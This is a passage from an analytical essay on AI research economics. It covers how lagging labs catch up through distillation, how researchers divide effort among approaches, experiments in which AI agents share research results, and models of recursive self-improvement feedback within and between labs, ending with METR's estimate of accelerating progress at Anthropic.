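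The study does not show that leading labs lack valuable secrets. OpenAI's estimated developer effect is 0.81, equivalent to about tenfold compute, but the standard error is 0.69, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a very large one. The regression also treats each method's benefit as constant across compute budgets, which is doubtful for scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer.

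### What the regression cannot trace

A period effect shows that models released later do better at the same compute, but not how their developers learned to improve them. Suppose ten labs all become four times as efficient in a year. The period effect would be the same whether they had read the same paper, hired from the same team or found the method independently, or whether half had distilled the other half's models. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know when each lab first used a method and where the lab learned it.

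The category a method's effect falls into can depend on timing. If one lab keeps a method secret for a year before rivals copy it, the method first raises that lab's developer effect and later the period effect. Because each developer has one fixed effect for the whole study, some of the change ends up in the model effects instead.

Access to a teacher model can also look like a proprietary advantage, and Mertens and colleagues include it in their definition of secret sauce. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. The compute OpenAI used to train those teachers does not count towards Phi's total, so Phi looks extremely efficient.

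Nvidia's Minitron 4B is a similar case. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters, then trained the smaller version on about 94 billion tokens with the larger one as its teacher. This training took about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which matches the figure in the study. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken roughly 300 times as much compute. A company that already has the larger model can therefore make Minitron with little compute, but one starting from nothing would have to train the larger model too.

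Distilling stronger models may also help explain why followers with far less compute do not trail by more. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If effective compute grows almost twelvefold a year at every lab, a tenfold deficit corresponds to a lag of about 11 months. If distillation made a follower three times as efficient, the lag would fall to about six months. This estimate is rough, but it is within the range of lags measured on public benchmarks and cyber tests, though shorter than the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks.

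### Developers with a fixed budget

Some developers cannot keep raising their spending at all. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts from the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit fully from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). The error in predicting text depends on effective compute, C:

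Error = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

After t years, the gap between the two developers is:

Gap = 1,070 × [(2.8 × 1.4)^t × C₀]^(−0.155) − 1,070 × [(2.8 × 1.4 × 3.57)^t × C₀]^(−0.155)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations. The gap first grows because the leader spends more, then shrinks because both errors approach the same minimum of 1.7.

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the low-budget developer's | Low-budget error | Leader's error | Gap | Lag in years |
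|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 |

The performance gap between the leader and the low-budget developer peaks after 3.3 years, but the time lag keeps growing. After ten years, the low-budget developer is almost five years behind, though the leader has reduced its error only slightly in those five years. In the catch-up equation, by contrast, a faster leader widens the gap and leaves the lag unchanged.

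The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nearly a decade. The evidence is also mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models with a low price per token had moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, but the gap was constant or widening when they used model size as a rough measure of training compute.

The model also assumes that every improvement in methods reaches the low-budget developer immediately. If that developer's methods improved only 1.5-fold a year while the leader's still improved 2.8-fold, the gap would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20 and still be 0.25 after ten years. Secrecy therefore delays convergence in this model but does not prevent it, because hardware keeps getting cheaper for everyone.

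Whether convergence matters depends on what people want from AI. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap between leaders and followers eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, if performance rises smoothly with compute. On measures without a limit, the gap can persist or grow.

A follower can narrow the gap in error rates and still fall further behind in the length of tasks its AI system can finish. If each step of a task fails independently with probability e, the system has an even chance of completing about 0.69 ÷ e steps. A leader with an error rate of 1 percent can complete about 69 steps, and a follower with 2 percent about 34. If the rates later fall to 0.02 and 0.2 percent, the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.18, but the leader can now complete about 3,470 steps and the follower only about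 350. An engineer who checks the work every few minutes would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave a system alone for a week would still pay for the leader's.

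## How a research community divides its effort among approaches

When ideas spread quickly, followers can catch up more easily, but all labs may also adopt the same approach. If that approach later stops improving, nobody will have developed an alternative. Progress therefore depends on both the number of researchers and how they divide their effort among approaches.

### Why sensible choices can leave too little variety

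The philosopher Philip Kitcher described the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A scientist who wants to be right will choose the method most likely to work. If everyone reasons this way, they all choose the same method, even though a tenth team on that method would add much less than a first team on another.

Suppose ten teams can choose between methods A and B, and only one of the methods can solve their problem. The evidence gives A a 70 percent chance of being the right one. A team using the right method succeeds 40 percent of the time, independently of the other teams. With n teams on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is:

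0.7 × (1 − 0.6^n) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6^(10 − n))

Suppose also that the first team to succeed wins a prize, and that all teams on the right method are equally likely to be first.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of a solution | Chance of the prize for each team on A | Chance of the prize for each team on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% | 7.0% | |
| 9 | 1 | 81% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
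| 7 | 3 | 92% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 93% | 11.1% | 6.5% |

Teams that only want to use the right method all choose A, and the problem stays unsolved 30 percent of the time. If teams want the prize instead, the first to switch to B raises its chance of winning from 7.0 to 12.0 percent, and the second raises its chance from 7.7 to 9.6 percent. A third would lower its chance from 8.6 to 7.8 percent, so eight teams stay on A and two use B. Kitcher concluded that a desire for credit can divide scientists among methods better than a pure desire for truth, though the best split in this example is six teams on A and four on B.

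The prize has this effect only if teams know roughly how promising each method is and how many rivals are using it. Secrecy between AI labs makes the number of rivals hard to judge. Benchmarks may also weaken the incentive to try an unusual method, because it sets no record until it beats a standard method that others have refined for years.

### Networks of experimenters

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how communication affects researchers' choice of method in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Researchers in the model choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They test whichever method they currently believe is better, look at the results of the researchers they are linked to, and update their beliefs.

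Suppose the old method works 50 percent of the time and the new one 51 percent. In ten trials, the new method will succeed four times or fewer about 35 percent of the time. If all the researchers see the same unlucky results, they may all abandon the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Unlucky results spread more slowly if the researchers form a ring and each shares results with only two neighbours, so some keep testing the new method. Zollman found that the ring took longer to agree than a fully connected group but was more often right.

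Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few researchers, their experiments are small or the two methods are nearly equal. The simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) fit this reply. In 10,000 runs for each network, groups rarely settled on the wrong answer, and they did so only in the fully connected network and on harder problems.

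AI researchers often work outside these conditions, since small experiments take few resources to repeat and some methods save a lot of compute. Methods whose benefit grows with scale are an exception, because researchers could all abandon such a method after reading one discouraging result from a small test.

### Search on a rugged landscape

David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) simulates communities that improve complicated designs instead of choosing between two methods. The simulation uses an NK landscape, in which a design consists of N yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depends on its own setting and on K other decisions, and the design's score is the average of these values (*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, 2026). If K is zero, people can find the best design by improving one decision at a time. If K is large,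 the landscape is rugged, and people get stuck at designs that no single change can improve, even though much better designs exist.

In each round of Lazer and Friedman's model, searchers copy a contact's design if it scores higher than their own. Otherwise, they try one change and keep it if it helps. On rugged landscapes, well-connected groups scored higher at first, but poorly connected groups later overtook them.

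A small example shows how this can happen. Three labs start with different approaches, X, Y and Z. X scores 50 and can reach 65, Y scores 40 and can reach 90, and Z scores 35 and can reach 60. Nobody knows these limits. Each lab makes one 5-point improvement a round, and improvements by labs on the same approach add up. In the open community, all labs immediately switch to the approach with the best score. In the separate community, they work alone for six rounds and then share everything.

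| Round | Open community, all on X | Separate community: X | Separate community: Y | Separate community: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| 1 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 50 |
| 6 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| 7 | 65 | | 85, with all labs on Y | |
| 8 | 65 | | 90 | |

The open community leads for two rounds and is behind from the sixth onward. Its three labs could have taken Y from 40 to 70 in two rounds by working on it together. But a lab working on Y alone would have needed six rounds to beat X, and its rivals could then have copied the result.

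The outcome depends on the problem. If X could reach 90 and Y only 65, the open community would get to 90 in three rounds and the separate one in seven.

Whether better-connected groups do better also depends on how people copy. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups search a landscape in an online game, and the better-connected groups did better. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews such work and suggests this happens because noisy copying can preserve enough variety for the fast spread of solutions to remain useful. In simulations by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic (2016), dense networks did worse when people copied the best performer but better when they copied the most common solution. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer (2018) found that when people saw each other's solutions only from time to time, their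 best solutions were as good as those of people working alone, and their average was as good as that of people in constant contact.

In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out how much communication different tasks need. If candidate solutions are unrelated, like guesses at a password, a failed guess gives no information about the others, and communication only prevents repeated guesses. Communication helps most when candidates share components, because one failed test can rule out every candidate that contains the faulty component.

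In their model, every wrong candidate branches into b new ones each round, and a report from one contact eliminates a fraction q of them. With d contacts, the number of wrong candidates changes each round by a factor of about:

b × (1 − q)^d

If b is 2 and q is 0.1, this factor is 1.06 with six contacts and 0.96 with seven. Wrong ideas therefore multiply when everyone in the group has six contacts and die out when everyone has seven.

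Simple rule-following programs matched the predictions closely. Groups of 40 language-model agents usually needed more contacts than predicted, partly because they often failed to report negative results. Letting the agents reason for longer did not help the group and often increased the number of contacts it needed. In a debugging task, longer reasoning reduced the average number of different components tested from 25.5 to 11.3, because the agents converged on the most informative options. Each agent was still at least as likely to finish the task alone as it was with less reasoning. This is close to Kitcher's problem, since better individual judgement left the group with less variety.

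### Concentration in AI research

Researchers have measured concentration in AI mainly through datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues studied Papers With Code and found that dataset use became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020, and that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. But researchers can apply very different methods to the same dataset, so this is only indirect evidence about the variety of approaches.

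In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to connect datasets and methods in a history of AI up to 2021. Until the late 1980s, US government funders gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight, and rival camps pursued many theories of how to build thinking machines. When the results disappointed, funders cut their support. The government then steered the field towards measurable tasks and judged methods by their accuracy on example datasets. This gave clear signals of progress and helped newcomers contribute quickly, but gave researchers less reason to pursue other goals, such as making systems explainable.

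Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI research after 2012. Koch and Peterson attribute this mainly to larger datasets and faster computers, which benefited deep learning more than its rivals, rather than to a major intellectual advance. They call the result a monoculture because the field concentrated on building ever-larger models at the expense of other lines of research.

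The same history supports the view that concentration was efficient. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up much of their freedom to set their own agenda. Deep learning has also kept working since their account ends. For example, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests novel problem solving.

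Concentration has benefits that Kitcher's argument leaves out, such as shared software, chips designed for one kind of calculation, and staff who can move between labs without retraining. Variety is also worth less when the leading approach is very likely to be right. If method A in the ten-team example has a 95 percent chance instead of 70, the best split raises the chance of a solution by only 2 percentage points over putting everyone on A, down from 23.

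The success of deep learning does not show what other approaches would have achieved with the same resources, and few researchers outside the leading labs have enough compute to find out. Neural networks were themselves unpopular for long periods, but small groups kept working on them and had a method ready when fast chips and large datasets arrived. The field could later concentrate on neural networks partly because it had not put all its effort into other approaches. Benchmarks helped with the switch, since a clear win in a public contest persuaded many researchers to change methods within a few years.

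### A simulation of benchmark choice

Benchmarks can also become concentrated because researchers prefer tests that others already use. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, simulate evaluators who arrive one at a time. With probability γ (gamma), an evaluator publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise, the evaluator chooses an existing benchmark i with a probability proportional to:

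A_i^1.5 × e^(−β × O_i)

A_i is the benchmark's popularity, which rises by 1 with each use. O_i is its "over-fit debt", which also rises by 1 with each use but falls slowly while evaluators use other benchmarks. β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused benchmarks.

The exponent of 1.5 makes popularity reinforce itself. Suppose β is zero and evaluators have used one benchmark 900 times and another 100 times. The popular one has 90 percent of past uses but gets 96 percent of new ones.

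Cebrian and colleagues measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of the benchmarks' shares, which equals 1 if evaluators use only one benchmark. When almost no new benchmarks appear, one benchmark dominates regardless of the penalty for overuse. Once the chance of a new benchmark reaches about 1 in 10,000 per step, the index falls below 0.2, and the penalty makes little difference.

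New benchmarks plausibly reduce concentration, but the reported threshold is hard to accept. At the threshold rate, a 10,000-step run would add only one benchmark on average, but an index below 0.2 requires more than five in use. The exponent is also assumed rather than estimated from data.

Real benchmarks appear frequently, but a few institutions still seem to account for much of their influence. Cebrian and colleagues scored the influence of language-model benchmarks by their citations and their popularity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Three institutions had nearly half the total, and the leading one had 31 percent, whereas the most prolific developer of AI models had produced only 17 percent of the models in their data. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports a concentration index of 0.042 for institutions, and a 31 percent share would contribute 0.096 by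 itself. The data also do not test the simulation directly, because it concerns concentration among benchmarks rather than among the institutions that create them.

### Communities of AI agents

AI agents make it possible to record nearly every attempt a community makes. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of nearly 12 days in which 13 agents worked on one problem without a manager or assigned tasks. The agents had to set the parameters of a new language model using 141 existing models, without training the new one. They published their results, including failures, in a shared record that all of them could search and build on.

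The agents made 1,703 contributions, of which 1,124 had a score. They reduced the new model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte of text. A conventionally trained model of similar size has an error of about 1.0. The first 18 scored contributions accounted for about 98 percent of the reduction, and the other 1,106 for the remaining 0.03 bits or so.

Most of the later work followed a single line of research. Other agents built on 194 of the 232 records within six hours, and they quickly abandoned most side branches. The best result descended from 144 earlier contributions, including some from each of the 13 agents. In Yin and Wang's terms, the agents made many incremental refinements and few radical resets.

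By 2 May, more than a third of the activity was in one cluster of similar ideas, and progress had stalled. Zhang and colleagues added displays of neglected ideas and told eight of the agents to look elsewhere if the largest cluster accounted for over 30 percent of activity. Within hours, an agent found a useful change to a neglected part of the model, and another used it to set a record. The gains that followed were small, from about 1.904 to 1.899.

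The run is weak evidence that narrow exploration substantially hurt the agents' results. Large gains often come early, and the agents may already have been close to the best result possible without training. The run had no comparison group, and the new displays and new instructions were introduced on the same day. The size of the largest cluster also depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same idea. With the system's default setting, that cluster would have held only about 8 percent of activity.

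In another project, two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a good system for detecting collisions in dashcam videos. One agent used Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both could see a shared leaderboard. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reports that for the first ten days the agents explored components designed for single images. Then an agent proposed V-JEPA 2, a component designed for video. V-JEPA 2 was used in more than half of all experiments and in all of the top 100.

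Li measures variety with entropy, which is high when agents spread their experiments evenly over many designs. Early in the project, the entropy was equivalent to an even spread over about 16 designs. It fell to the equivalent of about two as the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, then rose to about 45 because their instructions periodically required them to explore again.

Concentrating on V-JEPA 2 seems to have helped. In 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for randomly generated designs. But this comparison starts after the last major bug fix, when the agents had already learned from thousands of earlier experiments. On a second collection of videos, a different component did best. Bugs affected about 9,000 of the experiments, and 78 percent lack reliable records of which agent proposed them, so the evidence on how the two agents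 influenced each other is rough.

### Experiments with and without sharing

To isolate the effect of sharing results, researchers need to compare agents that share them with otherwise identical agents that do not. Park and colleagues did this by giving each agent the same resources in both conditions.

| Task | Best result without sharing | Result with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, five agents | 2.2% of games solved | 8.0% of games solved |
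| Packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, three hours | Score of 0.883 | Score of 0.945 |
| Smallest program that recognises handwritten digits accurately, four agents, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

It would take about 33 independent agents to match the team of five on ARC-AGI-3. But sharing did not help at first. Independent agents led on ARC-AGI-3 until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit task for about the first hour. On two ARC-AGI-3 games, a team of five splitting one agent's budget did worse than one agent with the whole budget.

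Lazer and Friedman found the reverse pattern, in which communication helps early and hurts later. The agents' instructions probably explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues told agents to claim distinct approaches, to adopt a colleague's only if it was clearly better, and even then to keep one variation of their own. Their experiment therefore tested sharing combined with instructions meant to preserve variety.

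The digit task shows how that protection can help. One agent had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. The agent combined part of its own design with the leading one, which led to the final 1,957-byte program. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a team of two that shared its work did no better than two independent attempts. Agents on these tasks may be unable to tell whether one partial solution is better than another.

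*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from sharing. Teams of five agents searched for formulas that fit scientific data on 100 problems, with the same number of calls to a small language model in each condition. The table shows the median number of different formulas per problem and the average error relative to independent agents, with 95 percent intervals.

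| Whose proposals an agent sees | Different formulas | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 8.5 | 1 |
| Everyone's | 7 | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.2) |
| A central agent's, which sees everyone's | 5 | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.2) |
| Those of the previous agent in a ring | 2 | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1) |

Sharing made the formulas less varied in every arrangement, but only the ring clearly increased the error. Zollman's model would suggest the opposite, because agents in a ring have the fewest contacts. The agents in the ring also took turns, each responding to the previous agent's latest proposal, so the ring differed in timing as well as in contacts. Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of formulas and the quality of the answer, so lost variety may not explain the ring's higher error. The model was also weak at the task, beating a constant guess on only 38 of the 100 problems even with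 ten independent agents.

Agents that work separately can still produce similar findings. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which independent agents converged on a small set of genes, and almost half of their top findings overlapped substantially. Agents with the same budget and access to a shared archive covered a wider range, and experts rated their findings as more novel and of higher quality. If copies of one model share its biases, as Trammell expects, they may need to see each other's work to avoid repeating it.

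A shared archive does not always prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes but still each built the same two software features within 13 minutes. They could see what others had finished, but they could not reliably see what others were about to try.

Agents also vary in how well they use shared work. Li, Sun and colleagues (*CoMind*, 2025) gave agents access to discussions and code that human contestants had published during 20 past data-science contests. Their own multi-agent system produced far fewer valid entries without this material. But the material did not improve the average result of a simpler agent, AIDE, which beat 51 percent of human contestants both without it and with a tool for finding relevant items, and 47 percent when given popular public code to work from.

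Other projects provide less evidence about the effect of sharing. In one test in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. The team also had specialised roles and debated proposals before testing them, so sharing may account for only part of the difference. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes about ten thousand agents whose labs apply to a panel for grants, but it only proposes a comparison with a central planner.

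### From agents to human researchers

Like the agents, human researchers probably tend to build on whatever leads a public ranking, and they also duplicate work that others have not announced. The experiments with people suggest that sharing works better when something preserves variety, such as imperfect copying or periods of separate work.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over from agents to people. An agent can adopt another agent's program within minutes, whereas a human group may need months to learn a new method and may have built its reputation and equipment around the old one. Slow adoption preserves variety, so people may need less protection against herding than agents do. But people need salaries and recognition, so a researcher with an unpopular approach may have to give it up before it works, whereas an experimenter can keep an agent on such an approach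 with one line of instructions.

Most of the agents' tasks also produced a reliable score within minutes or hours. A fundamentally new approach to AI might need years of work and a very large training run before anybody could tell whether it was better.

The agents in Agora could read about failed attempts, and some chose new directions because of them. AI companies, by contrast, publish their models' scores but few of their failures, so rivals can see which approach is winning and crowd into it without learning which variations others have already tried and abandoned.

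## How AI-assisted research links the progress of different labs

AI agents do research inside the companies that build them, so better AI can speed up work on its successors. AI researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. It can also involve several labs, since researchers at one company use ideas and AI tools from another.

### The feedback inside one lab

Burtsev starts with a single lab and measures its capability, x, by how cheaply its AI systems complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the cost adds about 0.69 to x. Capability grows at this rate:

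dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b is the lab's baseline research productivity, which depends on inputs such as staff and compute. The term f(x) falls as improvements get harder to find, and e^Φ is the speedup from AI assistance. Four quantities determine what an improvement does to later research:

- The gain, a, is how much a more capable AI could speed up research. A rise of 0.01 in x could make research about a percent faster.
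- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that gain that survives the development process. Labs lose some of it when AI-written code fails its tests or people cannot review results quickly enough.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement comes back as faster research. Burtsev mostly uses six months.
- The hardening rate, σ (here unrelated to the substitution between researchers and compute), is how quickly research gets harder. A rise of 0.01 in x makes further research about σ percent slower.

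Whether an improvement builds on itself depends on the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Suppose a lab makes a discovery earlier than expected and gains a head start of 0.1 in x, which cuts the cost of its tasks by about 10 percent. If R_AI is above 1, the head start grows over later development cycles. If R_AI is below 1, it shrinks, because the lab now faces harder problems without enough extra help to make up for them. With a gain of 3 and a hardening rate of 2, the outcome depends on closure:

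| Share of the gain that survives | Speedup from better AI | Slowdown from harder problems | Net change in research speed | R_AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 18% | −5% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 27% | 18% | +4% | 1.2 |

The AI is equally capable in both rows. The lab in the second row crosses the threshold by getting more of the AI's work through testing and review.

In the basic model, hiring more researchers does not have this effect. Doubling b would double the speed of progress in both rows but leave R_AI unchanged. A lab can therefore progress quickly with an R_AI below 1, or slowly with an R_AI above 1. Speed and R_AI are harder to separate in real labs, as Burtsev acknowledges, because more compute can also raise the gain or closure and shorten the development cycle.

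The delay limits how fast a head start can grow, but not whether it grows. A head start takes at least τ × ln 2 ÷ ln R_AI to double, however quickly the lab works. With a six-month delay, that is 3.6 years if R_AI is 1.1 and six months if R_AI is 2. A lab that has only just crossed the threshold would be hard to distinguish from one having a good year, because its head start would grow so slowly.

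If AI did all the research on fixed hardware and no gains were lost, R_AI would equal r, the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold.

### How long amplification can last

Burtsev expects any one approach to AI research to eventually run out of easy improvements. In the main scenarios, capability (x) starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1. The hardening rate is 2 ÷ (1 − x), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the halfway point and 20 when x is 0.9. Closure starts at 50 percent and rises towards 100 percent as AI improves. R_AI therefore rises at first as closure increases, then later falls towards zero.

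The scenarios place artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Burtsev set the baseline so that a world without feedback reaches AGI in 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. The table shows how the dates change with the gain.

| Gain (a) | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
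| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R_AI never comes near 1, but AI assistance still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third row, R_AI exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before AGI. Even so, AGI arrives in about half the time it would take without feedback.

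A new architecture or training method could raise the upper limit, which would immediately lower the hardening rate and start another period of amplification. By contrast, shortages of power and chips can delay the use of a capability that the software already makes possible, without necessarily changing R_AI.

No measurements support the chosen values of a, σ or χ, so the dates show only how sensitive the model is to those values. The table also shows that a small difference in feedback can matter much more for later stages of progress than for the next few years.

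### Several labs and the network reproduction number

An improvement at one lab can speed up research at other labs, whose improvements then speed up research at the first. Burtsev represents this with a matrix, K, with a row and a column for each lab. The entry K_ij is how strongly an improvement at lab j speeds up later research at lab i, divided by lab i's hardening rate. Each diagonal entry, K_ii, is lab i's own reproduction number.

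The network reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. It is the factor by which improvements eventually grow or shrink with each cycle as they circulate among the labs. For two labs with the same internal number, k, it is:

R_net = k + √(K_AB × K_BA)

Suppose labs A and B each have an internal number of 0.8, so an improvement would fade within either lab alone. If each also passes 0.3 to the other, the network number is 0.8 + √(0.3 × 0.3), or 1.1. If each passes 0.1 instead, it is 0.9. If A passes 0.3 to B but B passes nothing back, the product under the root is zero and the network number stays at 0.8.

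The next table shows the effect of an improvement of size 1 at lab A over time, with each development cycle as one step. Each cell is the sum of the effect remaining at A and the effect at B.

| Cycles | 0.3 in both directions | 0.1 in both directions | 0.3 from A to B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 |
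| 2 | 0.73 + 0.48 = 1.21 | 0.65 + 0.16 = 0.81 | 0.64 + 0.48 = 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.82 + 0.79 = 1.61 | 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.59 | 0.33 + 0.61 = 0.94 |
| 8 | 1.07 + 1.07 = 2.14 | 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.43 | 0.17 + 0.50 = 0.67 |

In the last column, the total rises for two cycles because B is still absorbing A's improvement. It then fades because B passes nothing back to A. Copying from a leader can help the follower a lot, but it cannot make the pair amplify improvements that would fade in each lab alone. If A passes 0.3 to B, B has to pass back more than about 0.13 for the network number to exceed 1.

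With more labs, weaker links are enough to cross the threshold. Ten labs with internal numbers of 0.8 would cross it if every lab passed slightly more than 0.022 to each of the others. Each of those ninety links might be too weak to detect, even though together they would determine whether improvements grow or fade.

The example also shows how data from one lab can mislead. In the second column of the table, the effect at lab A falls to 0.73, then recovers and eventually grows by 10 percent a cycle. If lab B closed, the effect at A would instead shrink by 20 percent a cycle. Someone who could see only lab A might miss this dependence and conclude that A's own feedback was strong enough to sustain the growth.

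The matrix leaves out duplicate discoveries and competition, both of which could weaken the network. It adds up everything a lab receives, so it counts the same discovery twice if it comes from two labs, although it is useful only once. Its entries also can't be negative, so the matrix can't represent one lab's progress hurting another's research. This could happen if a lab with a better model wins customers and uses the income to outbid its rivals for chips and staff.

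### Open, separated and competing labs

Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks. In the first, closed labs have strong internal feedback but share little with each other, and the leading lab has an internal number of exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, all three labs have internal numbers below 1 but share a lot with each other. The third consists of competing blocs of countries that invest more in research but learn from each other slowly and unequally. Its network number is about 1.15.

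| Network | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to first AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, although its labs do a third less research than the blocs.

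Burtsev chose all these numbers for illustration. Effort, delay and the strength of the links all differ between the rows, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from openness. With weaker links, the open ecosystem would lose its advantage. Burtsev also fixes the effort in each network in advance, whereas in Gan's model of racing labs, openness changes how much research the labs choose to do.

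### Links between sectors of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar network of research sectors, such as software, instead of labs. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better AI software could help engineers design faster chips, and those chips could run more AI researchers.

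Their growth model, like Jones's, assumes that ideas get harder to find. It has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, sectors improve each other's research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes "explosive", meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity, or infinite growth in finite time, within six years. This happened even when there were tasks AI could not yet do, as long as automation spread to them fast enough.

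In both models, a unit that could not sustain accelerating growth alone may be able to do so as part of a network. But the links between sectors are very different from the links between labs, because a chip company wants to sell to AI labs, while a lab has good reasons to keep its best methods from its rivals. A model with one software sector also cannot show what would happen if the labs within that sector stopped sharing.

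The economic loop is a useful addition to Burtsev's model, in which money and staff come from outside the feedback. If better AI raises a lab's revenue and the lab spends the money on research compute, part of the growth in b results from AI progress. Measuring only how much AI helps researchers would then understate the feedback.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about feedback inside a lab comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. It conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

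METR's published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate that the pace has doubled is therefore uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

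Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that a single strong model had caused a jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

In Burtsev's terms, these figures measure the speed of progress, dx/dt, but not R_AI, because more staff or compute could double the speed without any change in feedback. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

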